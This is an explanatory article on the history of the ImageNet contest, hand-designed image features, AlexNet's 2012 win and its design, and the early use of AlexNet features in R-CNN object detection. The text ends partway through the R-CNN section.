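# How the 2012 ImageNet result spread deep learning into medicine, agriculture and other applied computer vision

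## The ImageNet contest and computer vision before 2012

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) was a yearly contest, held from 2010 to 2017, in which research teams wrote programs to name the objects in photographs. In October 2012, a team from the University of Toronto won by about ten percentage points with a deep neural network later called AlexNet. Over the following years, researchers applied the same kind of network to images in medicine, agriculture and other fields.

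The contest's main task was image classification, in which a program names what a photograph shows by choosing from a fixed list of categories. Nobody has managed to write good rules for this by hand, because a dog standing in a field and the same dog curled up on a sofa have few pixel values in common. Researchers use machine learning instead. They collect a training set of photographs that people have already labelled, then run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a program until its outputs match the labels. A program could score perfectly on the training set just by storing it, so researchers measure its performance on a separate test set of photographs not used in training.

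If every group picks its own test photographs, a reader cannot tell whether a better score comes from a better method or from easier pictures. A benchmark removes that doubt by using the same dataset, task and scoring method for everyone. Hiding the test labels also matters, because a team that has them can try a hundred variants of its program and report the one that happens to suit those images, even without intending to cheat. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' own account, describes how ILSVRC handled this. Teams received the test images without labels, ran their programs on them and sent the outputs to an evaluation server. They learned their scores only when the competition closed. They could tune their programs on a separate validation set of 50,000 labelled images. The organisers took much of this design from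 PASCAL VOC, a contest on 20 categories that began in 2005, and the first ILSVRC ran as a side event to PASCAL VOC 2010.

### Building ImageNet

Vision researchers had almost no large public benchmarks before ImageNet, mainly because labels are expensive, as *Large-scale Image Classification* (Lin, Lv and colleagues) points out. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes how a group at Princeton University got around the expense.

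They took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms ("synsets") and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. A husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, and so on up to mammal. WordNet has around 80,000 noun synsets, and the group hoped to illustrate most of them with 500 to 1,000 photographs each, about 50 million in total.

They queried several image search engines for each synset. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so they added related queries. For "whippet", they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They also translated the search terms into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This yielded more than 10,000 candidate images per synset on average, but most were useless because only about one in ten search results showed what the query named.

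Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read a definition of the synset and marked the candidate pictures that contained the object. Because workers make mistakes and disagree about fine distinctions, several of them voted on each image. The group first had at least ten workers vote on a sample from each synset, and used those votes to calculate how likely a given tally was to be right. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat, so pictures of Burmese cats needed more votes.

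An independent group of people then rechecked a random sample of synsets from the mammal and vehicle branches and found 99.7% of the images correct. Russakovsky and colleagues later found 5 errors among 1,500 contest test images, the same rate. However, researchers who have since rechecked the contest's validation images estimate that over 6% of the labels are wrong. ImageNet grew from 3.2 million images in 5,247 synsets in 2009 to 14,197,122 images in 21,841 synsets by August 2014.

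### From database to contest

The organisers picked 1,000 synsets for the contest, none of which sat above another in the hierarchy, so the list could include "whippet" or "dog" but not both. In 2010 they drew the synsets at random and then removed obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they added a task that required locating the object, and replaced 321 synsets. They dropped "New Zealand beach", for example, because it is hard to draw a box around a beach. In 2012 they replaced 90 more with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120.

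The training images came from ImageNet. The organisers collected new photographs for the validation and test sets by the same procedure, because anyone could look up the labels of the published ones. The contest's dataset was far larger than those vision researchers had been using to compare their methods.

| Dataset | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 101 | commonly 15 to 30 training images per category |
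| PASCAL VOC 2010 | 20 | 19,737 |
| ILSVRC 2010 | 1,000 | 1,461,406 (1,261,406 training, 50,000 validation, 150,000 test) |

ILSVRC has 50 times as many categories as PASCAL VOC and 74 times as many images. In the 2012 editions, the object filled 35.8% of the frame in an average ILSVRC category and 24.1% in an average PASCAL VOC category, so a typical ILSVRC photograph is closer to a picture of a single object.

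### Top-5 error

With more than a million images, the organisers could give each only one label. If a photograph labelled "strawberry" also showed an apple, a program that answered "apple" would have named something in the picture but would be marked wrong if it were allowed only one guess. The contest therefore allowed five guesses per image.

Image *i* has the true label Cᵢ, and the program returns the guesses cᵢ₁ to cᵢ₅. Let d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ) be 0 if guess *j* matches the label and 1 if it does not. Over N test images, the top-5 error is

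error = (1/N) · Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ)

The minimum runs over the five guesses, so an image adds 0 to the sum if any guess is right and 1 if all five are wrong.

For example, a program might list five guesses, in order, for each of four test photographs labeled strawberry, whippet, geyser and syringe. It ranks the correct label second for the strawberry, first for the whippet and third for the geyser, but leaves "syringe" off its list for the fourth photograph. Its top-5 error is 1/4, or 25%, because one of the four lists lacks the correct label. Its top-1 error, which counts only the first guess, is 75%, because only the whippet was ranked first.

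Five random guesses among 1,000 equally common categories would give a top-5 error of 99.5%. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2010* (Berg, Li and Deng, 2010) reports an error of 80% for the organisers' simple baseline. In the first two years the organisers also calculated a hierarchical error, which penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a ship. The entries ranked in almost the same order on both measures, and from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error.

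### The hand-designed method

The strongest entries of 2010 and 2011 all measured small patches of the image, condensed the measurements into one long list of numbers, and fed that list to a linear classifier.

The measurements of a patch are called a local descriptor. The most common was SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which the computer scientist David Lowe developed. SIFT divides a patch into 4 × 4 cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each cell, which gives 16 × 8 = 128 numbers. These numbers describe the edges in the patch and change little when the light dims or the object shifts slightly. Lowe designed the method himself, without using training data.

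One photograph yields thousands of descriptors, but a classifier needs a list of fixed length. In *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues (2013) explain both the older solution, the bag of visual words, and the Fisher vector, which replaced it in their own contest entries. To build a bag of visual words, researchers cluster a large collection of descriptors and treat the centre of each cluster as a "visual word". They then assign every patch of a new image to its nearest word and represent the image as a histogram of how often each word occurs.

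Counting discards a lot, because two patches assigned to the same word can still differ. A Fisher vector keeps part of the difference. Each visual word *k* becomes a bell curve with a mean μₖ, a spread σₖ and a weight wₖ, the share of all patches that the word accounts for. For an image with T patches, where xₜ is the descriptor of patch *t* and γₜ(k) is the degree to which that patch belongs to word *k*, the vector contains two entries per word for each number in the descriptor:

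mean entry = 1/(T√wₖ) · Σₜ γₜ(k) · (xₜ − μₖ)/σₖ

spread entry = 1/(T√(2wₖ)) · Σₜ γₜ(k) · [(xₜ − μₖ)²/σₖ² − 1]

For each visual word, a Fisher vector records whether the image's patches lie, on average, above or below the word's usual value, and whether they scatter more or less than usual. Suppose a word has mean 10 and spread 2, and one image has patches at 12 and 12 while another has patches at 8 and 12. A histogram counts two patches for each image. The average deviation, divided by the spread, is +1 for the first image and 0 for the second, so their Fisher vectors differ.

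The last step, a linear classifier, multiplies every number in the vector by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. Researchers trained one classifier per category, 1,000 in all, and the five categories with the highest scores became the five guesses. They usually set the weights with a support vector machine (SVM), a method that looks for the widest possible gap between the category's training images and all the others.

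More flexible, non-linear SVMs had won PASCAL VOC in 2007 and 2008, but their training time grows somewhere between the square and the cube of the number of images. Going from the 5,000 training images of PASCAL VOC 2007 to the 1.26 million of ILSVRC 2010 would have multiplied that time by more than 60,000. Linear classifiers were practical to train at this scale, and they work well if the image vectors are long enough. In *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*, Sánchez and Perronnin lengthened the vectors by raising the number of visual words from 16 to 256. Top-5 accuracy rose from 97.5% to 98.2% with 10 categories and from 32.7% to 46.2% with all 1,000.

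Their best system used 1,024 visual words, descriptors reduced to 64 numbers, and four image regions (the whole picture and three horizontal bands), which produced a vector of 2 × 64 × 1,024 × 4 = 524,288 numbers for each photograph. Uncompressed, the vectors for the whole ILSVRC 2010 dataset would have filled about 2.8 terabytes, and the computer would have spent most of its time reading data. So they compressed the vectors and unpacked them one at a time during training. For each type of descriptor, the whole process took about three and a half days on one machine with 16 processors.

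In this method, researchers designed the descriptor and fitted the visual words to unlabelled patches. They used the photographs' labels, such as "whippet" or "geyser", only to set the weights of the final classifiers.

### The winners of 2010 and 2011

Eleven teams entered in 2010. To make entry easier, ImageNet (2010) supplied SIFT features already sorted into visual words, which suggests how settled the method was. The winner, a joint team from NEC Laboratories America, the University of Illinois and Rutgers University, reached a top-5 error of 28.2%. It combined SIFT with local binary patterns, a texture descriptor that records which neighbours of a pixel are brighter than it. The team encoded the descriptors in two ways and trained SVMs on the result. Much of its lead came from combining the two encodings. In the full results that ImageNet published, the team's entry with a single encoding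 had an error of 34.6%, slightly worse than the 33.6% of the runner-up, Xerox Research Centre Europe, which used Fisher vectors. The University of Tokyo came third with 44.6%.

Some categories were much harder than others. Berg and colleagues reported that the average error across all submissions was 12% for odometers and 92% for logwood, a tropical tree.

The Xerox team won in 2011 with an error of 25.8%, using compressed Fisher vectors and linear SVMs. Only four teams entered the classification task that year, and the University of Amsterdam came second with 31.0%. The 2010 winner's error was 28.2%, but the organisers had since changed almost a third of the categories, so the two winning results are not directly comparable. Sánchez and Perronnin, two members of the Xerox team, also ran their system on the 2010 test images and got 25.7%, 2.5 points better than the 2010 winner. This was not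 a blind test, because the organisers had released the labels for those images after the contest. The improvement came mostly from greater scale: ten times as many patches per image, longer vectors, and a second descriptor for colour. With SIFT alone, the error was 32.1%.

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network also starts from small patches, but training determines what it measures in them. Its basic part is the filter, a small grid of weights. At every position in the image, the network multiplies the pixel values under the grid by the weights and adds up the products. For example, a 3 × 3 filter might have −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. On a patch of even brightness, the result is 0. On a patch whose left column has brightness 20 and whose right column has 220, each row gives 200, for a total of 600. This filter detects vertical edges, and its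 results across the image form a map of where those edges are.

A layer contains many filters and produces one map for each. The network typically sets negative values to zero and shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps, so it can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners. Later layers can respond to larger patterns. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. The final layer computes a weighted sum as the score for each category, much as a linear classifier does.

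Nobody chooses the weights in the filters. They start as random numbers, and the first outputs are worthless. For each training photograph the network converts its scores into probabilities, and the training procedure calculates a loss, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If that probability is 0.1 the loss is 2.3; if it is 0.9 the loss is 0.1. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers and calculates, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each weight *w* moves a small step the other way:

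new w = w − η · (∂loss/∂w)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02. Training repeats this step for small batches of photographs and goes through the training set many times.

Sánchez and Perronnin also set the weights of their linear classifiers by small steps of this kind, but these corrections did not change SIFT. In a convolutional network, the corrections reach even the first filter, so misnaming a whippet changes how the network measures edges. Such networks dated from the 1980s, and by 2011 few vision researchers expected them to win a contest on ordinary photographs. A large one has millions of weights, and setting them well takes a great deal of computing and far more labelled pictures than PASCAL VOC or Caltech-101 contained.

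## The 2012 result and what produced it

Six teams entered the classification task of ILSVRC 2012, and five built their entries on Fisher vectors. The sixth, SuperVision, consisted of two graduate students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. They entered a convolutional network that learned from raw pixel values. The table gives each team's best top-5 error, in per cent, from ImageNet's published results.

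| Team | Classification | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| SuperVision, with extra ImageNet data | 15.3 | 33.5 |
| SuperVision, supplied data only | 16.4 | 34.2 |
| ISI (University of Tokyo) | 26.2 | 53.6 |
| Oxford VGG | 27.0 | 50.0 |
| XRCE/INRIA (Xerox and a French institute) | 27.1 | not entered |
| University of Amsterdam | 29.6 | not entered |
| LEAR-XRCE (a second joint Xerox team) | 34.5 | not entered |

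Using only the supplied training data, SuperVision beat the runner-up by 9.8 points, or almost 10,000 of the 100,000 test photographs. Less than one point separated the next three teams. None of the three beat the 25.8% error rate that won Xerox the 2011 contest, although the organisers had changed 90 categories since then. To check whether chance could explain SuperVision's lead, Russakovsky and colleagues resampled the test images many times and recalculated the error rates. The 99.9% confidence intervals were 16.04% to 16.80% for SuperVision and 25.71% to 26.65% for the Tokyo team.

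In the localisation task, a program also had to draw a box around the object. A guess counted only if the category was right and the area shared by the drawn box and the true box was more than half of the area they covered together. A box of the right size placed too far right by 30% of its width has a ratio of 70/130, or 0.54, and passes. At 40%, the ratio is 60/140, or 0.43, and the box fails. Oxford came second with a type of detector that had led the field for years. SuperVision simply trained a model to predict the box's coordinates and won by 15.8 points.

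### Why accounts give both 15.3% and 16.4%

Both figures come from SuperVision, but from different entries. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) describe both in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. A single network of the kind now called AlexNet had an error of 18.2%. Averaging the predictions of five such networks reduced it to 16.4%. The team then trained two more networks on the whole ImageNet release of autumn 2011, about 15 million images in 22,000 categories, and fine-tuned them on the contest images. Averaging the predictions of all seven networks gave an error of 15.3%.

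The paper's abstract compares 15.3% with the 26.2% of the runner-up, a team from Tokyo, and many later accounts repeat those figures. The organisers use 16.4% to compare results across years because they count only entries trained on the supplied images. This figure is also fairer for comparing methods, since the Tokyo team used no extra images and also combined several classifiers. A single network from the winning team still beat Tokyo's combination by 8 percentage points.

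### Where the network was ahead and where it was not

SuperVision did better than the Tokyo team in nearly all of the 1,000 categories, according to ImageNet's published analysis of the contest. It led by 52 points on weasels and by 39 on Great Danes. Tokyo's largest leads, on fountains, jigsaw puzzles and chain-link fences, were only 6 points. Both systems did poorly on plain tools. SuperVision recognised 31% of the ladles and 36% of the hatchets, while Tokyo's program recognised 11% and 13%.

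The localisation results were less one-sided. SuperVision beat Oxford in 825 categories, but Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting avocados to zucchinis*, found that SuperVision's accuracy fell faster than Oxford's as objects got smaller. They rated each category by how often a box copied from one photograph would fit the object in another. For basketballs, the box fits less than 0.2% of the time, because the ball is small and can be anywhere in the picture. The two systems tied at 40.4% accuracy on the 225 hardest categories by this measure, and Oxford did better on still smaller objects, leading by 65 points on volleyballs.

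SuperVision also owed much of its lead to animals and plants. It named and located 76.8% of natural objects, 25 points more than Oxford's 51.4%. For man-made objects its lead was 8 points, at 57.0% against 48.6%. Texture seems to be part of the reason. Among photographs that SuperVision had classified correctly, it located 65% of the objects with no texture and 82% of those with the most. Oxford's share stayed between 65% and 68% at every level of texture.

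### From a photograph to five guesses

AlexNet needs an input of fixed size, so the team shrank each photograph until its shorter side measured 256 pixels and cut out the central square. They subtracted the average training image from each square and gave the network a patch of 224 × 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each patch contains 150,528 numbers.

The first of the eight layers moves 96 filters across the patch in steps of four pixels. Each filter covers 11 × 11 pixels in all three colours and produces a map of 55 × 55 values. After training, some of these filters responded to edges at particular angles and others to blobs of colour. Pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 block, then reduces the maps to 27 × 27. The second layer applies 256 filters to these maps, and pooling reduces its output to 13 × 13. The third, fourth and fifth layers follow with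 no pooling between them, and a final round after the fifth leaves 256 maps of 6 × 6, or 9,216 numbers.

The remaining three layers are fully connected, meaning that every unit has a separate weight for every number in the layer before. The sixth and seventh layers have 4,096 units each, and the eighth has 1,000, one per category. The network turns the final scores z into probabilities with the softmax function:

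pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If there were only three categories, with scores of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be 87%, 12% and 2%. The five most probable categories become the five guesses.

The weights can be counted from the filter sizes in the paper. Each first-layer filter has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, so the layer's 96 filters have 34,848 in total. The sixth layer has 9,216 × 4,096 weights, more than a thousand times as many. The last column gives the number of multiplications needed for one patch, which is the number of weights in a filter times the number of values the layer produces.

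| Layer | Filters or units | Weights | Share of weights | Multiplications (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 of 11 × 11 × 3 | 34,848 | 0.1% | 105 |
| 2, convolutional | 256 of 5 × 5 × 48 | 307,200 | 0.5% | 224 |
| 3, convolutional | 384 of 3 × 3 × 256 | 884,736 | 1.5% | 150 |
| 4, convolutional | 384 of 3 × 3 × 192 | 663,552 | 1.1% | 112 |
| 5, convolutional | 256 of 3 × 3 × 192 | 442,368 | 0.7% | 75 |
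| 6, fully connected | 4,096 | 37,748,736 | 61.9% | 38 |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 27.5% | 17 |
| 8, fully connected | 1,000 | 4,096,000 | 6.7% | 4 |

The network has 60,954,656 weights, plus about 10,000 constants that the units add to their sums. The fully connected layers hold 96% of the weights, but the convolutional layers do 92% of the multiplications because they reuse each filter at hundreds or thousands of positions. *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks* (Krizhevsky, 2014) gives nearly the same split for networks of this type in general. The team therefore had two separate problems, because the convolutional layers made training slow and the fully connected layers had enough weights to memorise the training set.

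### Making training fast enough

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton listed the rectified linear unit (ReLU) as the most important unusual feature of their design. Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum x and passes it through a fixed function. Most earlier networks used tanh(x), which flattens out towards 1 for large positive inputs and −1 for large negative ones. At x = 3 its slope is only 0.01. Backpropagation multiplies corrections by this slope as it passes them back through the unit, so the weights behind it hardly change. A ReLU computes max(0, x), whose slope is 1 for every positive input. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached 25% training error six times faster than the same network with tanh. The paper gives no figure for the effect of ReLUs on ImageNet accuracy.

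The team trained the network on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips built for 3D graphics that carry out many multiplications in parallel. Each NVIDIA GTX 580 card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so they split the filters evenly between two cards. To save time, the cards exchanged data only at certain layers. Filters in the second, fourth and fifth layers took input only from the maps on their own card, which is why a second-layer filter is 48 maps deep although the first layer produces 96. About 90 passes through the training images took five to six days.

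The two-card network lowered top-1 error by 1.7 points and top-5 error by 1.2 compared with a one-card network that had half as many filters in most convolutional layers. The gain came from the network's larger size, which the second card made possible. The comparison probably understates the benefit, because the team left the smaller network's last convolutional layer and fully connected layers at full size. The network did not have to be split, and by 2014 Krizhevsky was training an unsplit version with almost the same number of weights in 98 hours on one newer card.

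Two smaller changes also reduced the top-5 error. In the first two layers, the team scaled down a filter's response wherever neighbouring filters responded strongly at the same position, which lowered the error by 1.2 percentage points. Overlapping the pooling blocks lowered it by another 0.3 points.

### Keeping the network from memorising

Each label was one of 1,000 categories and so carried about 10 bits of information. The 1.2 million labels together carried about 12 million bits, while the network had 60 million weights to set. The team expected the network to overfit, meaning it would fit the training photographs closely but do badly on new ones, and used two main methods to counter this.

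The first was data augmentation, which makes altered copies of the training images that keep their labels. If a whippet moves a few pixels to the left, almost every input number changes, but the image should still be labelled "whippet". The team cut 224 × 224 patches at random from the 256 × 256 images and mirrored them, which gave up to 2,048 versions of each photograph. They reported that without these extra versions, overfitting would have forced them to use much smaller networks, but they gave no error rate for that case. They also shifted the colours at random to imitate changes in lighting, which lowered top-1 error by more than one percentage point. When testing, they averaged the predictions for ten patches of each photograph, which lowered top-5 error on the 2010 test images from 18.3% to 17.0%.

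The second remedy was dropout. For every training image, the program switches off each unit in the sixth and seventh layers with a probability of one half. Because each unit is off half of the time, the others cannot depend on it to correct their errors. During testing, all the units are active and the program halves their outputs to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

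Three months before the contest, the AlexNet group published a comparison of results with and without dropout, which the AlexNet paper itself does not include. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, tested an earlier network on the ILSVRC 2010 images. Its top-1 error was 48.6% without dropout and 42.4% with it. The best Fisher-vector system had an error of 45.7%, so the network beat the older method only with dropout. However, the paper's appendix shows that the version without dropout also lacked the two large fully connected layers, so the 6.2-point difference reflects the combined effect of dropout and the layers it made usable.

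These are the effects on accuracy that the AlexNet paper reports, in percentage points:

| Change | Lower top-1 error | Lower top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| More filters, spread over two GPUs | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Scaling down responses next to strong ones | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Overlapping pooling | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Random colour shifts in training | over 1 | not given |
| Averaging ten patches per test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
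| Averaging five networks | not given | 1.8 |
| Keeping a middle convolutional layer | about 2 | not given |

Adding these figures together does not explain the 9.8-point lead. The team changed one thing at a time in an otherwise finished network, and two improvements that correct the same mistakes would each get credit for them. The list also omits or only partly covers ReLUs, dropout and the random patches, which the team thought a network of this size needed.

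### Earlier contest winners trained on GPUs

Before AlexNet, a group at IDSIA, a research institute in Switzerland, had been winning image-recognition contests since 2011 with convolutional networks and GPUs. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) describes a fast GPU program for such networks. The group ran it on two types of card, one of which was the GTX 580, the model that the Toronto team later used.

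Their best-known win was the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark of 2011. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012), the organisers' report, describes a dataset of 51,840 images of signs in 43 classes, taken from video filmed on German roads. The organisers put all the pictures of any one physical sign in either the training set or the test set. They also had people classify the test images.

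| Entrant | Correct |
|---|---|
| IDSIA, committee of convolutional networks | 99.46% |
| Best individual person | 99.22% |
| Average person | 98.84% |
| Sermanet and LeCun, one convolutional network | 98.31% |
| Random forest on hand-designed features | 96.14% |
| Simple linear classifier on hand-designed features | 95.68% |

IDSIA's networks had much in common with AlexNet. They learned their filters from labelled pixels, kept the largest value in each block, were trained on randomly distorted copies of the images and ran on GPUs, and the group averaged the predictions of 25 networks. But the networks used tanh instead of ReLUs, and their published recipe does not include dropout. So neither ReLUs nor dropout was necessary to beat hand-designed features on traffic signs.

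Traffic signs are a much narrower problem than ILSVRC, though. They come in standard shapes and colours, each image is already cropped to one sign, and a simple linear classifier got almost 96% right. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a historical survey, credits the IDSIA system with the first superhuman visual pattern recognition in a controlled competition. It also describes the domain as highly restricted and says that GPU-trained networks of this kind were not a scientific breakthrough.

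Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, attributes the modest effect of the Swiss wins to their smaller datasets. That explanation fits the group's work on traffic signs, but not all of its work. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012), published eight months before the ILSVRC result, also describes a network trained on 938,679 images of handwritten Chinese characters in 3,755 classes. That is more than three quarters as many images as ILSVRC supplied, and nearly four times as many classes. The network's error was 6.5%, compared with 10.0% for the best earlier method. However, the images were only 48 × 48 pixels and greyscale, so each contained about one sixty-fifth as many numbers as an AlexNet input. Nobody had yet won with such a network on a million varied colour photographs at AlexNet's resolution.

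### Data, computing, learned features and engineering

All six teams in 2012 had the same 1.2 million labelled photographs, so data alone cannot explain why one finished so far ahead. It may explain why a neural network won in 2012 and not in 1995. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton took this view in an epilogue they added to their paper in 2017, calling the ImageNet dataset "the essential missing ingredient" and giving much of the remaining credit to the people who had developed convolutional networks over many years.

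Their experiments support this only in part. One network pretrained on the 15 million images had an error of 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for one trained on the contest images alone, but the pretrained network also had an additional convolutional layer. On an older ImageNet release with 8.9 million images and 10,184 categories, their top-5 error was 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the best previously published result. The network made about a third fewer errors than its rival, as it had on the 1.2 million images of ILSVRC 2010, so the 20-point lead is weak evidence that more data favours the network. A better test would be to train both methods on a tenth of the photographs and see whether the lead disappears, but the paper does not report one.

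Computing power was necessary, but other teams could get it too. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that GPU code ran 50 to 100 times faster than ordinary code on a standard computer. If AlexNet had trained 50 times more slowly, one run would have lasted more than eight months, and the team needed many runs to settle the design. However, the GTX 580 was a video game card that any of the other teams could have bought, and Amsterdam had trained its 2011 entry on a GPU. The Fisher-vector teams also ran long computations. Sánchez and Perronnin's took three and a half days per descriptor type, not much less than AlexNet's five or six days.

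The older method also improved with scale, though the Toronto team had found a neural network design that gained more from it. The XRCE/INRIA team, which used the older method, submitted one entry with 64,000 numbers per photograph and another with about a million. Their error rates were 33.4% and 27.1%, respectively.

The main evidence for learned features is the effect of depth. When the team removed any one of the middle convolutional layers, top-1 error rose by about two points. None of these layers holds more than 1.5% of the weights, so lost capacity alone is unlikely to explain the increase. The network had also lost a stage of processing between simple edges and whole objects, and the Fisher-vector entries had no comparable series of learned stages. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) kept the filters of a similar network trained on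 ImageNet, retrained only the final classifier, and beat the best results on two older benchmarks, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256. The filters must have captured something useful beyond the contest's categories. Even so, Zeiler and Fergus wrote that there was no clear understanding of why such networks performed so well.

Engineering skill is the hardest of the four to measure. Hsu recounts that Sutskever persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet in 2011 because Krizhevsky had already written fast GPU code for small images and was unusually good at making GPU code run quickly. Krizhevsky then spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. According to the paper, this work included lowering the learning rate by hand three times, whenever progress stopped. The team also found that pulling all weights slightly towards zero at each training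 step, usually a guard against overfitting, was needed for the network to learn even the training images well.

In March 2025, after five years of talks, the Computer History Museum and Google released the source code of the 2012 version of AlexNet. Many programs called AlexNet were already available, but some were reconstructions from the published paper. Anyone can now use the original code to repeat the team's experiments.

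The Swiss results help narrow down what was new in AlexNet. Fast GPU code, learned filters, distorted training images and averaging were all available earlier, and they were enough to win contests on traffic signs and handwriting. They may not have been enough for ImageNet. In July 2012, the Toronto group's own network without dropout was three points worse than Fisher vectors, even though it already had five convolutional layers and over a million training photographs. The best candidate for what was new in October is therefore a way to keep a very large network from overfitting. That need not have required dropout, since later researchers trained deeper networks with other techniques and relied on dropout less. However, the evidence is one imperfect comparison, and IDSIA did not enter ILSVRC 2012, so the contest did not compare the two designs directly.

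## How vision researchers were persuaded

Convolutional networks were heavily used in the 1990s, but most vision researchers dropped them when support vector machines came in. In a prologue added in 2017 to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that, around the time of the contest, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, and his collaborators. The conference's objection was that the paper used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most of the field believed that people had to design such a system by hand, from a detailed understanding of the task, and assumed that a network would never learn to name objects in ordinary photographs from labelled examples alone.

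The sceptics had some reason to doubt neural networks, which had done best on small images such as handwritten digits. Vision researchers regarded these as toy problems. Jitendra Malik of the University of California, Berkeley, one of the sceptics, told Hinton that he would need results on the real photographs the field used.

Many researchers also doubted that very large datasets would help. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, recalls in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) quotes Jia Deng, the lead author of the 2009 ImageNet paper, recalling that critics asked him why anyone would try to recognize thousands of objects before they could recognize even one.

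### The workshop of October 2012

The organisers presented the 2012 results at a workshop of the European Conference on Computer Vision. The size of the win impressed the attendees. At the previous year's pace, the same drop in error would have taken about four years.

*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) describes a vigorous debate about what the 2012 ImageNet result meant. It reduces the debate to one question, which was how far the result would carry over to detecting objects in PASCAL VOC, the older contest on 20 categories. Some participants also wondered whether other groups could repeat the result or whether it depended on one team's choices.

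Researchers also worried about training. The procedure adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, but the loss of a deep network has many local minima. Training can settle in any of them, with no guarantee that it will be a good one. The linear SVMs of the older method do not have this problem, because their loss has no local minima that are worse than the global minimum.

### R-CNN and object detection

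In object detection, a program has to find every object of the listed categories in a photograph, some of which may be half hidden, and draw a box around each. Progress on the PASCAL VOC detection benchmark was slow from 2010 to 2012, with small gains from combining existing systems.

The usual score is mean average precision (mAP). For each category, the program ranks all its boxes by confidence. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a true box enough, by the same measure as in the ILSVRC localisation task. Suppose the test photographs contain two cars, and the program's three most confident boxes for cars are correct, incorrect and correct, in that order. When it finds the first car, 1 of 1 boxes is correct, and when it finds the second, 2 of 3 are. The average precision for cars is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 83%. The mAP is the mean of this figure over all categories.

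AlexNet could not locate objects as it stood, because it gave one set of guesses for a whole picture. One option was to train a network to predict the coordinates of the boxes around objects, but another group that tried this scored only 30.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007. Another option was to slide the network across the image and classify every position. Researchers had done this for faces and pedestrians using networks with two convolutional layers. AlexNet has five, and after the fifth, each unit responds to an area 195 pixels wide and neighbouring units are 32 pixels apart, which makes it hard to place a box precisely.

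Girshick and colleagues, a Berkeley group that included Malik, instead took candidate boxes from an existing program and used the network only to describe their contents. They called the method R-CNN, for "regions with CNN features". It processes a photograph in four steps:

1. A program called selective search proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object of any kind.
2. R-CNN stretches or squeezes each region, with a little of its surroundings, to 227 × 227 pixels.
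3. A network of AlexNet's design turns each region into 4,096 numbers, the output of its seventh layer.
4. One linear SVM per category scores those numbers. Where two boxes of a category overlap heavily, R-CNN keeps only the one with the higher score.

The region proposals and the SVMs came from older methods, and only the features were new. A rival system from the University of Amsterdam (UVA) used the same region proposals with SIFT and visual words, which made the comparison unusually clean. The table gives results on the PASCAL VOC 2010 test images.

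| System | mAP (%) |
|---|---|
| Deformable part model, with hand-designed edge features | 33.4 |
| UVA, with the same proposals as R-CNN | 35.1 |
| SegDPM, top of the leaderboard at the time | 40.4 |
| R-CNN | 50.2 |
| R-CNN with a final correction of the boxes | 53.7 |

The paper's main comparison is 53.7% against 35.1%. However, the 53.7% includes a final correction that predicts a better box from the network's output, which the other system did not have. Without it the score is 50.2%, a fairer figure for the features alone and still 15 points ahead.

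PASCAL VOC had far too few labelled objects to train a network of this size, so the group pretrained it on the 1.2 million ILSVRC photographs, using category labels but no bounding boxes. They then replaced the final layer, which had 1,000 outputs, with one that had 21, for the 20 PASCAL categories and "background". They fine-tuned the whole network on regions from PASCAL images at a tenth of the original learning rate, so that the new training would adjust the old weights without wiping them out. Because regions with objects are rare, they included 32 in every batch of 128.

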